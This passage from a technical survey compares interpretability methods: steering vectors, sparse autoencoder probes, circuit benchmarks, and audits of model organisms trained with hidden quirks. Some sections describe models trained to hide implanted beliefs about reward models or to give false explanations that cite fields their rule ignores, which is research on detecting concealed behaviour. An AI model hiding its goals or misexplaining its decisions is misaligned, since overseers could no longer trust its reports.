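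Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, compared methods on about 50 real datasets, using neural networks and boosted decision trees. On neural networks, Shapley sampling ranked first on more than 59% of the datasets for each of four faithfulness metrics, and no other method exceeded 12%. The metrics may favor Shapley sampling, so this result doesn't justify always using it. All four mask inputs and measure how the prediction changes, which resembles what Shapley sampling does, and Han and colleagues found that methods do best on tests that resemble their own perturbations. Sithakoul and colleagues don't relate the rankings to properties of the datasets, but they published their results for each dataset, so someone could add measures of interaction and correlation and check whether these predict where Shapley sampling doesn't rank first.

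### Which properties have the most support

A property helps a selector only if it changes which method is best, and there is less evidence for such properties than for those that affect accuracy in general.

| Property | Evidence that it affects accuracy | Evidence that it changes the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity, including interactions | Several studies: Katakam; Lee and colleagues; Selbæk and Hammer | Two studies: Katakam; Lee and colleagues, mainly on handmade networks |
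| Correlated inputs | Two studies with different definitions of a right answer: Clark and colleagues; Selbæk and Hammer | One study: Selbæk and Hammer |
| Irrelevant inputs | One study: Katakam | None |
| Architecture | Several studies: Clark and colleagues; Lee and colleagues; Longa and colleagues; Selbæk and Hammer | One study, on graph networks: Longa and colleagues |
| Classifying graphs or nodes | One study: Longa and colleagues | One study: Longa and colleagues |

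The evidence is weakest for irrelevant inputs because the two relevant experiments disagree. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, nearly every method gave almost no credit to inputs that had no effect on the prediction, even on trained networks. The exception, DeepLIFT, failed on the handmade networks because of a software fault. In Katakam's experiment, irrelevant inputs received far more credit, but the networks may have used them. To resolve the disagreement, researchers would need to vary the number of irrelevant inputs while keeping the function the same, and separately check how much each trained network relies on those inputs.

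## Properties of activations and of labelled examples

Attribution methods depend on the function a model computes from its inputs. Steering vectors, probes and sparse autoencoders depend on how the model represents a concept in its activations, and on whether the examples used to find the concept clearly distinguish it from other concepts. Researchers can measure some of these properties before using the method, which makes those properties good candidates for features of a case.

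### When steering vectors work

The usual recipe for a steering vector is Contrastive Activation Addition. Each example is a question with two answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the honest answer. Researchers run the model on the question followed by each answer, record the residual stream at the answer token in a middle layer, and subtract. The steering vector is the average difference:

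s = average of (activation with the matching answer − activation with the other answer).

To steer the model, they add λs to the residual stream, where λ sets the strength.

Subtraction removes whatever the two runs share, such as the topic of the question, and averaging the differences should remove whatever else is unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose activations had only two numbers and two pairs gave the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The steering vector is their average, (3, 0). Its cosine similarity to each difference is 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If the differences were (3, 4) and (3, −4), the steering vector would be the same, but its cosine similarity to each difference would be only 0.6, so it would describe neither pair well. Low cosine similarity therefore suggests that no single direction represents the behaviour.

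The other natural check is how far apart the two classes lie along the steering direction. The discriminability index d′ divides the distance between the class means by a typical standard deviation within a class. If the means are at 1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ is 4, and about 2% of each class falls on the wrong side of the midpoint (assuming normal distributions). If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% falls on the wrong side. Steering moves every activation the same distance along this direction, so it should be unreliable when an activation's position along it is a poor predictor of the behaviour.

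Steering is often unreliable. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 40 datasets with two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. The paper measured steerability as the slope of the logit difference between the two answers as the steering multiplier λ rises from −1.5 to 1.5. On several datasets, steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on nearly half of the questions. One cause was the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the matching answer was "A" and others when it was "B", although the researchers had balanced the letters in the training examples.

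The two models tended to be steerable on the same datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.77, or 0.59 when the prompts at test time differed from those used to build the vector. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. An auditor could therefore learn something about a new model from results on an old one. But both models saw the same examples, so the correlation could arise because some concepts are hard to steer or because some datasets are badly written.

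*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked to activations to explain why steering is unreliable. The study built vectors from 250 pairs for each of 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B. Depending on the dataset, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 3% to 50% of test questions. Datasets with higher directional agreement and higher d′ had larger effects and fewer of these reversals. Braun's longer treatment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector on most datasets, and that vectors for steerable behaviours stabilised with fewer pairs.

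High agreement does not ensure that steering works well, however. Braun also built vectors from prompts that began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. The differences then agreed so well that ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500, but steering worked no better. Presumably the repeated instruction adds the same difference to every pair, even if that difference has little to do with how the model behaves without the instruction. A threshold for agreement would therefore apply to only one style of prompt.

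Braun also reports that classifiers could separate the two classes almost completely even on datasets where steering worked badly. This is weak evidence that the information was there in another direction, because the classifiers were trained on only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can nearly always separate its own training data, even if the labels are random.

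The broadest test so far is by Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, who used six models from three families and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (total variance of the matching activations + total variance of the others).

Across combinations of dataset and layer, its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Directional agreement correlated with steerability nearly as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82. This is unsurprising, because the average cosine similarity would be roughly √(SNR/(1 + SNR)) if the two classes varied independently. The number of dimensions the differences occupy was a weak predictor of steerability.

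Pooled over all the models, the SNR's correlation was 0.76, which means that it accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability. It was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed average differences between datasets, so the SNR also helps to identify the layers where a given behaviour is easiest to steer. (The rank correlation was lower, at 0.56.)

Part of the relationship between SNR and steerability may come from how they are measured. Steerability measures the effect of adding one more copy of s, and a longer s shifts the activations more. The SNR also rises with the length of s. Length can't be the whole explanation, since directional agreement ignores it and predicts almost as well. The share of questions that move the wrong way, which Braun and colleagues used, is also less affected by length than the slope is.

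To find out why the SNR works, Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations as a true direction plus random interference from other directions. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the average difference matched the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of interfering directions. This supports the idea that the SNR detects whether averaging has found the true direction. But the simulation assumes that a true direction exists, which is in doubt for behaviours that don't steer.

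A selector also needs an alternative when steering is likely to fail. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a rule based on two scores for each concept, one linear and one nonlinear. If both are low, the concept is absent at that layer and no steering method will work. If only the nonlinear score is high, the concept is present but averaging differences will miss it, and amplifying units of a sparse autoencoder might do better. If the linear score is high, ordinary steering should work. On 24 concept families, the linear score correlated with the effect of steering at 0.72 to 0.87. The advice to switch to sparse autoencoders is only a suggestion, and steering with their units has problems too. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tried to predict which units steer well from how close each lies to its neighbours, but the rank correlation was only −0.49 in the condition with the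 strongest signal.

Researchers disagree about how much the best layer for steering varies. Tan and colleagues found it "remarkably consistent" across datasets and used one layer per model. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that it varied greatly with the concept, so steering at a fixed layer can look unreliable when it would have worked at another. The second study used concepts written out as definitions instead of multiple-choice datasets, which may explain the difference. It too found that directional agreement, computed before any steering, was a good guide to the best layer.

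None of these predictors can explain why a steering vector works on one question and backfires on another in the same dataset. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) addresses this by using the model's hidden states to predict, before the model has finished its answer, whether a particular steering attempt will succeed.

### Sparse autoencoders in a portfolio of probes

The number and quality of the labelled examples are the obvious properties to examine for probes. A sparse autoencoder might help when labels are scarce, because a probe has less to learn if it starts from units that each stand for a single concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They passed Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token through a sparse autoencoder, kept the 16 or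 128 units whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those units. They compared this probe with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression.

Their main test, the "quiver of arrows", measures how much sparse autoencoder probes add to a portfolio of five standard methods. For each task, they choose the method with the best score on validation data and record its score on separate test data. They do this once with the standard methods alone and once with the sparse autoencoder probes added, then compare the average test scores. The score is the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

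With plenty of balanced data, the selector chose a sparse autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding probes to the portfolio can lower the test score when the selector chooses by validation score, although this could not happen with a selector that always picked the best probe for the test data. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while a new probe scores 0.92 on validation by luck and 0.88 on test. The selector switches to the new probe, and the test score falls by 0.02.

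Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The selector chose sparse autoencoder probes on up to 40 tasks, but adding them as an option never meaningfully improved average performance. This differs from the invented examples used earlier to explain selectors and maps, where the number of labelled examples decided which method performed best.

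Choosing by validation score is unreliable when the validation data are unlike the test data, as when some labels are wrong or the inputs change after training. For both cases, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average. In one task, the inputs changed from English to French. A unit that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, because it responded to the English words more than to the idea. The quiver test also cannot be used to choose an audit tool if nobody has labelled examples of the hidden behaviour.

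Sparse autoencoders did show one strength on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single autoencoder unit agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the unit must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. Logistic regression could also be used to find the mislabelled ones.

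Earlier work reported an advantage for sparse autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to weak baselines. Sparse autoencoder probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With each unit's highest value anywhere in the prompt, they did so on 19.6%. Adding a baseline probe that uses the whole prompt and learns which tokens to attend to reduced this to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that studies with positive results also differ in their classifiers and choice of units, so weak baselines may not fully explain the conflict.

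Two later papers support this finding. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used synthetic activations in which the true concepts are known. The best sparse autoencoder detected these concepts with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for logistic regression, so noisy language data can't be the reason for the gap. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced new sparse autoencoders that beat older ones on a popular benchmark, but improved only marginally on them on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

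### Circuits and causal variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests how far method rankings depend on the task and the model. It compares methods on tasks such as arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out who received an object, using four language models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B.

Half of the benchmark concerns circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out a task. To test a circuit, the researchers replace everything outside it with activations from a changed prompt and measure

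f = (circuit's score − score with everything replaced) / (full model's score − score with everything replaced),

where the score is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the changed prompt. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes. One metric, CPR, is the average of f, so it rewards circuits that favour the right answer even more strongly than the full model does. The other, CMD, is the average distance of f from 1, so it penalises any departure from the full model.

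The ranking of methods varies between models. Activation patching on every connection, which is slow but exact, had the lowest CMD on the object task in GPT-2 Small, at 0.02. On the same task in Qwen 2.5, it scored 0.49, while a faster approximation scored 0.01. On a small network with a planted circuit, it ranked the connections worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because they gave it too few examples, as it is so slow, and because it tests each connection alone. It can therefore miss redundant pathways like those in the two-node network described earlier.

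A selector has less to gain from these reversals than they might suggest. Mueller and colleagues do not calculate the gap between the single best method and the best method per case, but it can be calculated from their scores. Seven methods have a CMD for all 11 combinations of model and task. The best of them, EAP-IG-inputs, has an average CMD of 0.068. It applies attribution patching to connections and averages the gradients over several steps. A perfect selector would average 0.055, and random circuits score about 0.7.

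On CPR, where higher is better, the corresponding averages are 1.56 and 1.66, calculated from scores compiled by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. About three-quarters of that gap comes from one case, multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where a method that scores whole components instead of connections reached 1.87 and EAP-IG-inputs reached 1.05. That task has only 50 test questions. On CMD, the component-scoring method was among the worst in the same case. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method appears to depend on the metric.

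An alternative to selecting one method is to combine several. An ensemble that averages the scores of four circuit methods had the highest CPR, or tied for it, in all three cases its developers tested. It needs no features or map, but the user has to run all four methods.

The rest of MIB concerns causal variables, which are intermediate quantities the model might compute, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. To test a proposed location for the carry, researchers copy the activations there from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, into the run on 17 + 25. If the location is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The methods differ in how they divide up the activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions by training on such swaps. The others learn only which neurons, principal components or sparse autoencoder units to swap.

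DAS was usually best, and sparse autoencoder units were generally no better than neurons. The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the expected effect, averaged over layers, for the variable that holds the answer to a multiple-choice question. The colour questions have 110 training examples and the science questions have 2,251.

| Method | Colour, Gemma 2 | Colour, Llama 3.1 | Science, Gemma 2 | Science, Llama 3.1 |
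|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 | 94 | 88 | 88 |
| Neurons | 84 | 86 | 82 | 85 |
| Principal components | 57 | 65 | 78 | 84 |
| Sparse autoencoder units | 73 | 80 | 70 | 74 |

Sparse autoencoders do better than principal components on the colour questions but worse on the science questions. Mueller and colleagues suspect that 110 examples are too few to find good principal components, whereas the sparse autoencoders had already been trained on other text. The number of examples may therefore affect which of the two methods does better, though the tasks also differ in other ways. Knowing this would not help a selector, because DAS does best in all four columns.

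No method found the carry convincingly. Results were at chance for Gemma 2 and only slightly better for Llama 3.1, which unlike Gemma 2 reads a two-digit number as one token. Perhaps neither model computes a carry, so there was nothing to find. Alternatively, more flexible methods might find one. Arad and colleagues report that two nonlinear extensions of DAS beat the original by around 10 points at locating facts about cities in Llama 3.1, but they warn that a sufficiently flexible method may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

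### Locality in vision models

Capability is easy to look up, so it would be a convenient predictor of interpretability if the two were related. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision transformers, two trained on labelled images and four general-purpose "foundation" models such as CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and showed people images that strongly activated one of the autoencoder's units, with heatmaps of where the unit responded. Participants then either clicked where they expected the unit to respond in a new image (localizability) or described in words what it represented. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

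The larger of the two label-trained models scored 86 for localizability, where 50 is chance, and the four foundation models scored between 71 and 80. Localizability was predicted by locality, which is how concentrated a unit's response is in a small part of the image (correlation 0.91, p = 0.011). A model's broad agreement with people about which kinds of object are similar also predicted it (correlation 0.84). Image classification accuracy and two other measures of performance did not significantly predict it.

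The 377 participants make each model's score fairly precise, but the correlations are based on only six models. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.91 runs from 0.38 to 0.99. Colin and colleagues call it a rank correlation, but with six models and no ties, the nearest possible rank correlations are 0.89 and 0.94, so it is probably a Pearson correlation. They also tried several other predictors, which raises the chance that one would correlate strongly by luck.

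The evidence for the negative result is even weaker. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant. The observed correlation between classification accuracy and localizability was −0.48, which is compatible with anything from a strong negative to a moderate positive relationship. Capability was therefore not a dependable guide to localizability among these six models, but the study can't show that the two are unrelated.

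Locality might also predict localizability partly because both come from the same heatmaps. The written descriptions provide a check, since people's agreement about what a unit represents does not depend on where anyone clicks. This agreement had a correlation of 0.82 with locality, which was only just significant. Participants' confidence was no substitute for these tests, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest localizability.

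Researchers can compute locality without recruiting human participants, which makes it an attractive feature for a map. But Colin and colleagues tested only one explanation method, so their results are evidence about which models people will find hard to interpret, not about which method to use.

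## How the behaviour was trained into the model

The training that gives a model organism its behaviour can also change the model in other ways. If a tool detects these other changes instead of the behaviour, it will seem more effective on model organisms than on models that acquired their behaviour in some other way.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this training changes a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the subject. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and computed, at a middle layer,

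trace at a position = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation).

They then turned the trace into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt that leads the model to name what the vector represents. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top words included "Culinary" and "masterful". When they added the trace to that model's activations and prompted it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a method for baking a cake.

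The study covered 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An investigator agent that saw the traces and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the traces did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes all the time. They tested this on three models by replacing the part of the activations that lies along the trace with the original model's values. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in two, as expected if the trace comes from overfitting. In the third, replacing activations along almost any direction made predictions worse, so the result on web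 text is hard to interpret.

If overfitting is the cause, mixing unrelated text into the training data should weaken the traces, because a constant bias towards cakes makes a model worse at predicting other text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the subject weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one of the three models, however, mixing also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to instil. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

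These traces could make model organisms too easy as tests. A tool may succeed because the model represents cakes all the time, which a model that acquired the habit naturally might not do. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, report this problem in auditing exercises that Slocum created by implanting false facts. The logit lens showed the facts before anyone had asked a related question. They also argue that such models shouldn't be dismissed, because some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, and a future model with a hidden goal might represent that goal constantly too.

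### Seven ways to train the same behaviour

The most direct test of how much the training method matters is *The Model Organism Lottery* by Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026). They trained the same three harmless behaviours into models in different ways and checked whether interpretability methods worked equally well on all the models. The behaviours were giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of military matters.

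The researchers used three kinds of training data:

- demonstrations, in which the model learns to imitate answers that show the quirk;
- documents that describe the quirk indirectly;
- preference pairs, in which the model learns to favour an answer with the quirk over one without it.

They used each kind alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. All six add the quirk after the model's normal training. The seventh, integrated preference training, adds the preference pairs to the model's normal preference training, where they make up less than 2.5% of the data. This is closer to how a company might give a model a quirk by accident. The researchers could use this method on OLMo 2 1B, one of the two base models, because its developers published the training data. The other, Gemma 3 1B, had already finished its normal training, so Szablewski and colleagues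 gave it an extra round of preference training on the OLMo data and added the quirk during that round.

Training each of three quirks into two base models by seven methods gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the cake training on OLMo with the data in a different order, and five repeat the submarine training on newly generated data, bringing the total to 61.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models by distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the answers of a "teacher". Each teacher had the quirk, and each student started from the other base model, which lacked it. Most teachers were the trained models described above, and the rest were ordinary models prompted to show the quirk.

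### Matching how often the quirk appears

Suppose training on demonstrations produces a model that mentions submarines in 80% of its answers on military topics, and training on documents produces one that does so in 20%. If a tool finds the quirk only in the first model, demonstrations may leave clearer traces, or the first model's quirk may just be stronger. A map built from such models could show training method as an important feature even if the strength of the quirk fully explained the tool's results.

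Szablewski and colleagues therefore measured each model's quirk expression rate, the share of relevant prompts on which it shows the quirk. They used 435 prompts per quirk, and a language model judged the answers. They then adjusted the learning rate and the length of training until all the methods gave similar rates for the same quirk. On OLMo, the rates were 23% to 31% for cakes, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 75% to 81% for submarines. Without any quirk training, the rates were about 3%, 3% and 21%.

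They also checked that the models rarely showed their quirks on unrelated prompts, and that an investigator could not guess the quirk from ordinary answers. The OLMo submarine models trained on documents failed the second check, so the main results leave out the document-trained submarine models.

The researchers had to vary the amount of training to equalise the rates. For the cake quirk on OLMo, document training without unrelated data used 960 examples, while preference training with unrelated data used 13,504. The experiment therefore compares whole recipes and can't show which part of a recipe makes the difference. Models with equal rates may also differ in other ways, such as in which prompts trigger the quirk. In an online summary of an earlier version of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the same team acknowledges that the quirks probably still differ in ways a single rate can't capture.

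### Which models were hardest to read

The four white-box methods were activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that first estimates how later layers would transform an activation. Each method used the difference between the quirky model's activations and those of an earlier checkpoint without the quirk, on prompts unrelated to the quirk. For the oracles and steering, a language model that did not know the quirk guessed it from the results.

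Integrated preference training gave the lowest or second-lowest score for activation oracles and steering on essentially every quirk and both base models. Distilled students were also hard to audit. With activation oracles, the investigator was right 16.3% of the time on students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained models. Accuracy was lowest, at 5.6%, on students whose teachers had learned from preference pairs.

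Karvonen and colleagues had concluded that activation oracles match or exceed the best earlier methods on auditing benchmarks. This can be true even if the oracles usually fail, because the other methods may fail more often. Szablewski and colleagues also made the task harder by asking the oracles only general questions.

They suggest that directly trained models are easy to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it doesn't pick up that style. The students of prompted teachers don't fit this explanation well, because they were easier to read than the students of trained teachers even though their own teachers never trained on the unnatural data. But some of them also showed the quirk on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary conversation, so the comparison is confounded.

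The logit lens results for OLMo show how much the ranking of training methods depends on the quirk. The table gives the average probability that the logit lens assigned to quirk-related words at the best of three layers.

| Training method | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
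| Preference pairs alone | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations alone | 0.04% | 0.1% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.1% | left out |
| Documents alone | 2.4% | 0.04% | left out |

Models trained on demonstrations alone were by far the easiest to read for the submarine quirk, with 20 times the score of integrated training, but among the hardest for the Italian food quirk. Many of the smaller values are within the noise, which Szablewski and colleagues estimated by searching each model for the other quirks. The 2.4% for integrated training on Italian food comes from the middle layer, where they report that the logit lens found nothing above the noise for this quirk, so it is weak evidence against the rule that integrated training is hard to read.

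The base model mattered too. For Italian food, the ranking of training methods was similar on OLMo and Gemma, but for cakes it was quite different. The submarine models trained on newly generated data were consistently harder to read than the originals, though they showed the same quirk at a similar rate.

Reordering the training data made little difference, which suggests that the other differences are not just due to chance variation between training runs. But Szablewski and colleagues tested reordering only on the cake quirk, which was hard to read in most versions. Scores near zero have little room to vary, so order might matter more for the other quirks.

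### Why mixing gave different results

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo with activation oracles, it made the quirk much harder to find in two, made it much easier to find in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a large reduction with a tenth as much unrelated data.

The studies may disagree partly because only one matched the strength of the behaviour between mixed and unmixed models. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents about the subject fixed, so when mixing weakened the behaviour, the traces could weaken with it. Szablewski and colleagues trained each mixed model until its quirk was about as strong as in the unmixed one, which sometimes took many more examples. For the cake quirk in OLMo, preference training used about 6,750 pairs with the quirk in the mixed version and about 2,700 in the unmixed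 one. The extra training may have restored some of the trace.

The effect of mixing also depends on the tool. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares the logits of the two models instead of their activations. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most during fine-tuning, then finds the tokens that appear on the most lists. It found more relevant words than the method of Minder and colleagues at every mixing ratio, including when there was twice as much unrelated data as quirk data. A model that is hard to audit with one tool may therefore be fairly easy to audit with another, and a selector needs such differences to choose between tools.

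Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend against adding chat data by default. In all six comparisons on their own models, doing so made the written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, partly because the models copied the formatting of the added chats. Their models already had almost no readable activation traces for the chat data to remove. They suggest training on preference pairs instead of demonstrations and then averaging the trained weights with those of the original model, which preserves more of the original's abilities.

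### Access to a reference model

A tool that compares two models needs a reference model, usually the one the suspect model was trained from. Szablewski and colleagues also tried activation oracles and the logit lens without a reference. Having one helped whenever the results rose above the noise. For the submarine model trained on demonstrations alone, the logit lens gave related words a probability of 69% at the final layer when applied to the difference between the models, and about 0.001% when applied to the suspect model alone. Presumably the activations mostly reflect what the model is about to write, and subtracting the reference removes most of that.

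The differences between training methods also changed when the auditor had no reference. For Italian food, activation oracles performed very differently across versions with a reference, but about equally well on all of them without one. The effect of training history therefore depends on what the auditor has access to, so a map should include both.

Szablewski and colleagues also tried using a "sibling" as the reference instead of the suspect's direct ancestor. The sibling had gone through similar normal training without the quirk. Activation oracles and steering often gave similar results with either reference, but the logit lens results differed widely. An auditor who has only a sibling might therefore do better to avoid the logit lens.

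A developer usually has earlier checkpoints of its own models, but an outside auditor may have none. There are two possible substitutes:

- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes how to make a reference by training a harmless model to match the suspect's activations, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ.
- *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models with different architectures by learning a shared set of units for both. It presents the method as a first step that needs rigorous validation afterwards.

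Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, so even with a good reference model, a concept both models have may look new. An auditor can also miss a behaviour that the reference already has, because subtracting the reference removes the evidence. An auditor who suspects that a model learned a behaviour from its original training text would need a reference from before the model was trained on that text, or one trained on different text.

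### How far the results apply

The models in *The Model Organism Lottery* have about one billion parameters, far fewer than the models that auditors care most about. Kocher and colleagues applied their method to a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, that had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and had then been trained to hide them. The method surfaced words related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that recipes score higher if they contain it. This shows that comparing models can work at that size, but it doesn't show whether the training method matters as much as it does in smaller models.

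To test the effect of training, Wang and colleagues trained three kinds of medical bias into 163 models with eight billion parameters and had an investigator agent look for it. For bias about race, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models that kept more of their medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). For bias about gender, it revealed less in models that kept more of their general chat quality (−0.40). All three white-box tools they tried helped with race, but steering made the results worse for age, so which tools work depends on the behaviour in these larger models too.

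Three harmless quirks are a small sample. The submarine quirk was the most frequent and the easiest to read with the logit lens, but it differs from the other two in many ways, so its frequency may not be why it was easy to read. To find out, researchers would need to train the same quirk at several strengths. A model that deceives its users might also represent its behaviour quite differently from one with a harmless quirk, such as recommending pasta.

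Integrated training changed only one stage of normal training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages to be harder to detect, because the model has more time to combine them with everything else it learns, but they did not test this. If they are right, the quirks in even their hardest directly trained models may be easier to detect than those in real cases.

### Training history on a map

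The results are strong evidence that training history affects how well a method works, at least in small models, but much weaker evidence that it changes which method works best. Activation oracles are scored by the percentage of correct guesses, steering by a rating from 1 to 5, and the two lenses by probabilities. These scores cannot be compared directly, so it is unknown how much better it would be to choose the best method for each case than to use the single best method throughout. Researchers could measure this by having the same investigator use each tool on every model and scoring the final answers in the same way. The 56 AuditBench models allow a comparison closer to this, and audit success on them also varied with training method.

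Training history would also be hard to place on a map like PILOT's, where each feature adds a fixed amount to a method's expected score. When training changes from mixed preference pairs to demonstrations alone, the logit lens's score rises from 9.5% to 68.7% for the submarine quirk but falls from 1.9% to 0.1% for the Italian food quirk, so no fixed amount can represent both changes. The researchers could add a feature for each combination of quirk and training method, but most combinations have only one model per base model, leaving little evidence for each.

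An outside auditor may not know how a model was trained, but could try to estimate it from something measurable. Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of the OLMo models and found that the logit lens worked better on those with higher scores on a general knowledge test (rank correlation 0.76). But the 19 models cover all three quirks, so part of the correlation may come from differences between the quirks.

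Another option is to choose the tool with the best expected score over the plausible training histories. Suppose that tool A scores 90 on models trained on demonstrations and 10 on models with integrated training, while tool B scores 40 on both. If p is the probability that the suspect's behaviour came from demonstrations, tool A's expected score is

90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 80p,

which is higher than 40 only if p is above 37.5%. On a benchmark made entirely of models trained on demonstrations, tool A would win easily. An auditor who thinks that the behaviour probably arose during a company's normal training should choose tool B.

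## What the model says about itself and how complex its rule is

An auditor who doesn't know a model's training history can still ask the model to explain its decisions. A tool that looks inside the model should be most useful when that explanation is missing or false. Zhong and colleagues designed the 720 Pando models, released in April 2026, to test this. The models differ in whether they explain themselves truthfully and in how complex their decision rules are, and the benchmark varies how many decisions the auditor sees.

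### How Pando works

Each model makes one kind of yes-or-no decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a safety policy. Each input has ten fields. Five have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as the price.

Zhong and colleagues trained each model to follow a rule, which was a randomly generated decision tree. A tree of depth 1 tests one field. In a tree of depth 4, every path from the top to an answer tests the same four fields, though the order and thresholds can differ between branches. They fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 examples of each rule and kept only the models that followed their rule on more than 95% of new inputs.

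A third of the models learned only to make decisions. Another third also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and the rest learned to give false explanations that cite only fields the rule ignores. For example, a model might flag a request because oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. A model trained to give false explanations would make the same decision but cite an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score.

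To test a tool, the researchers run a model on ten random inputs and show GPT-5.1 the inputs, the model's decisions and the tool's output. GPT-5.1 infers a rule for the model's decisions. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other inputs, and the score is the share of the model's decisions it predicts correctly. The ten inputs are the same for every tool. To get the model's own explanation, they start its answer with the decision and the word "because", then have it generate ten more tokens.

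### One rule and ten cars

One of the models decides whether to buy a car by a single field. These are the ten examples, without the six fields that don't matter here:

| Year | Drive | Seats | Miles per gallon | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | All-wheel | 6 | 35 | No |
| 2002 | All-wheel | 7 | 55 | No |
| 2019 | Front-wheel | 3 | 58 | No |
| 2017 | Front-wheel | 4 | 55 | No |
| 2014 | Front-wheel | 2 | 45 | No |
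| 2009 | Front-wheel | 2 | 30 | Yes |
| 2009 | Front-wheel | 6 | 25 | Yes |
| 2018 | All-wheel | 8 | 27 | Yes |
| 2024 | Front-wheel | 5 | 59 | No |
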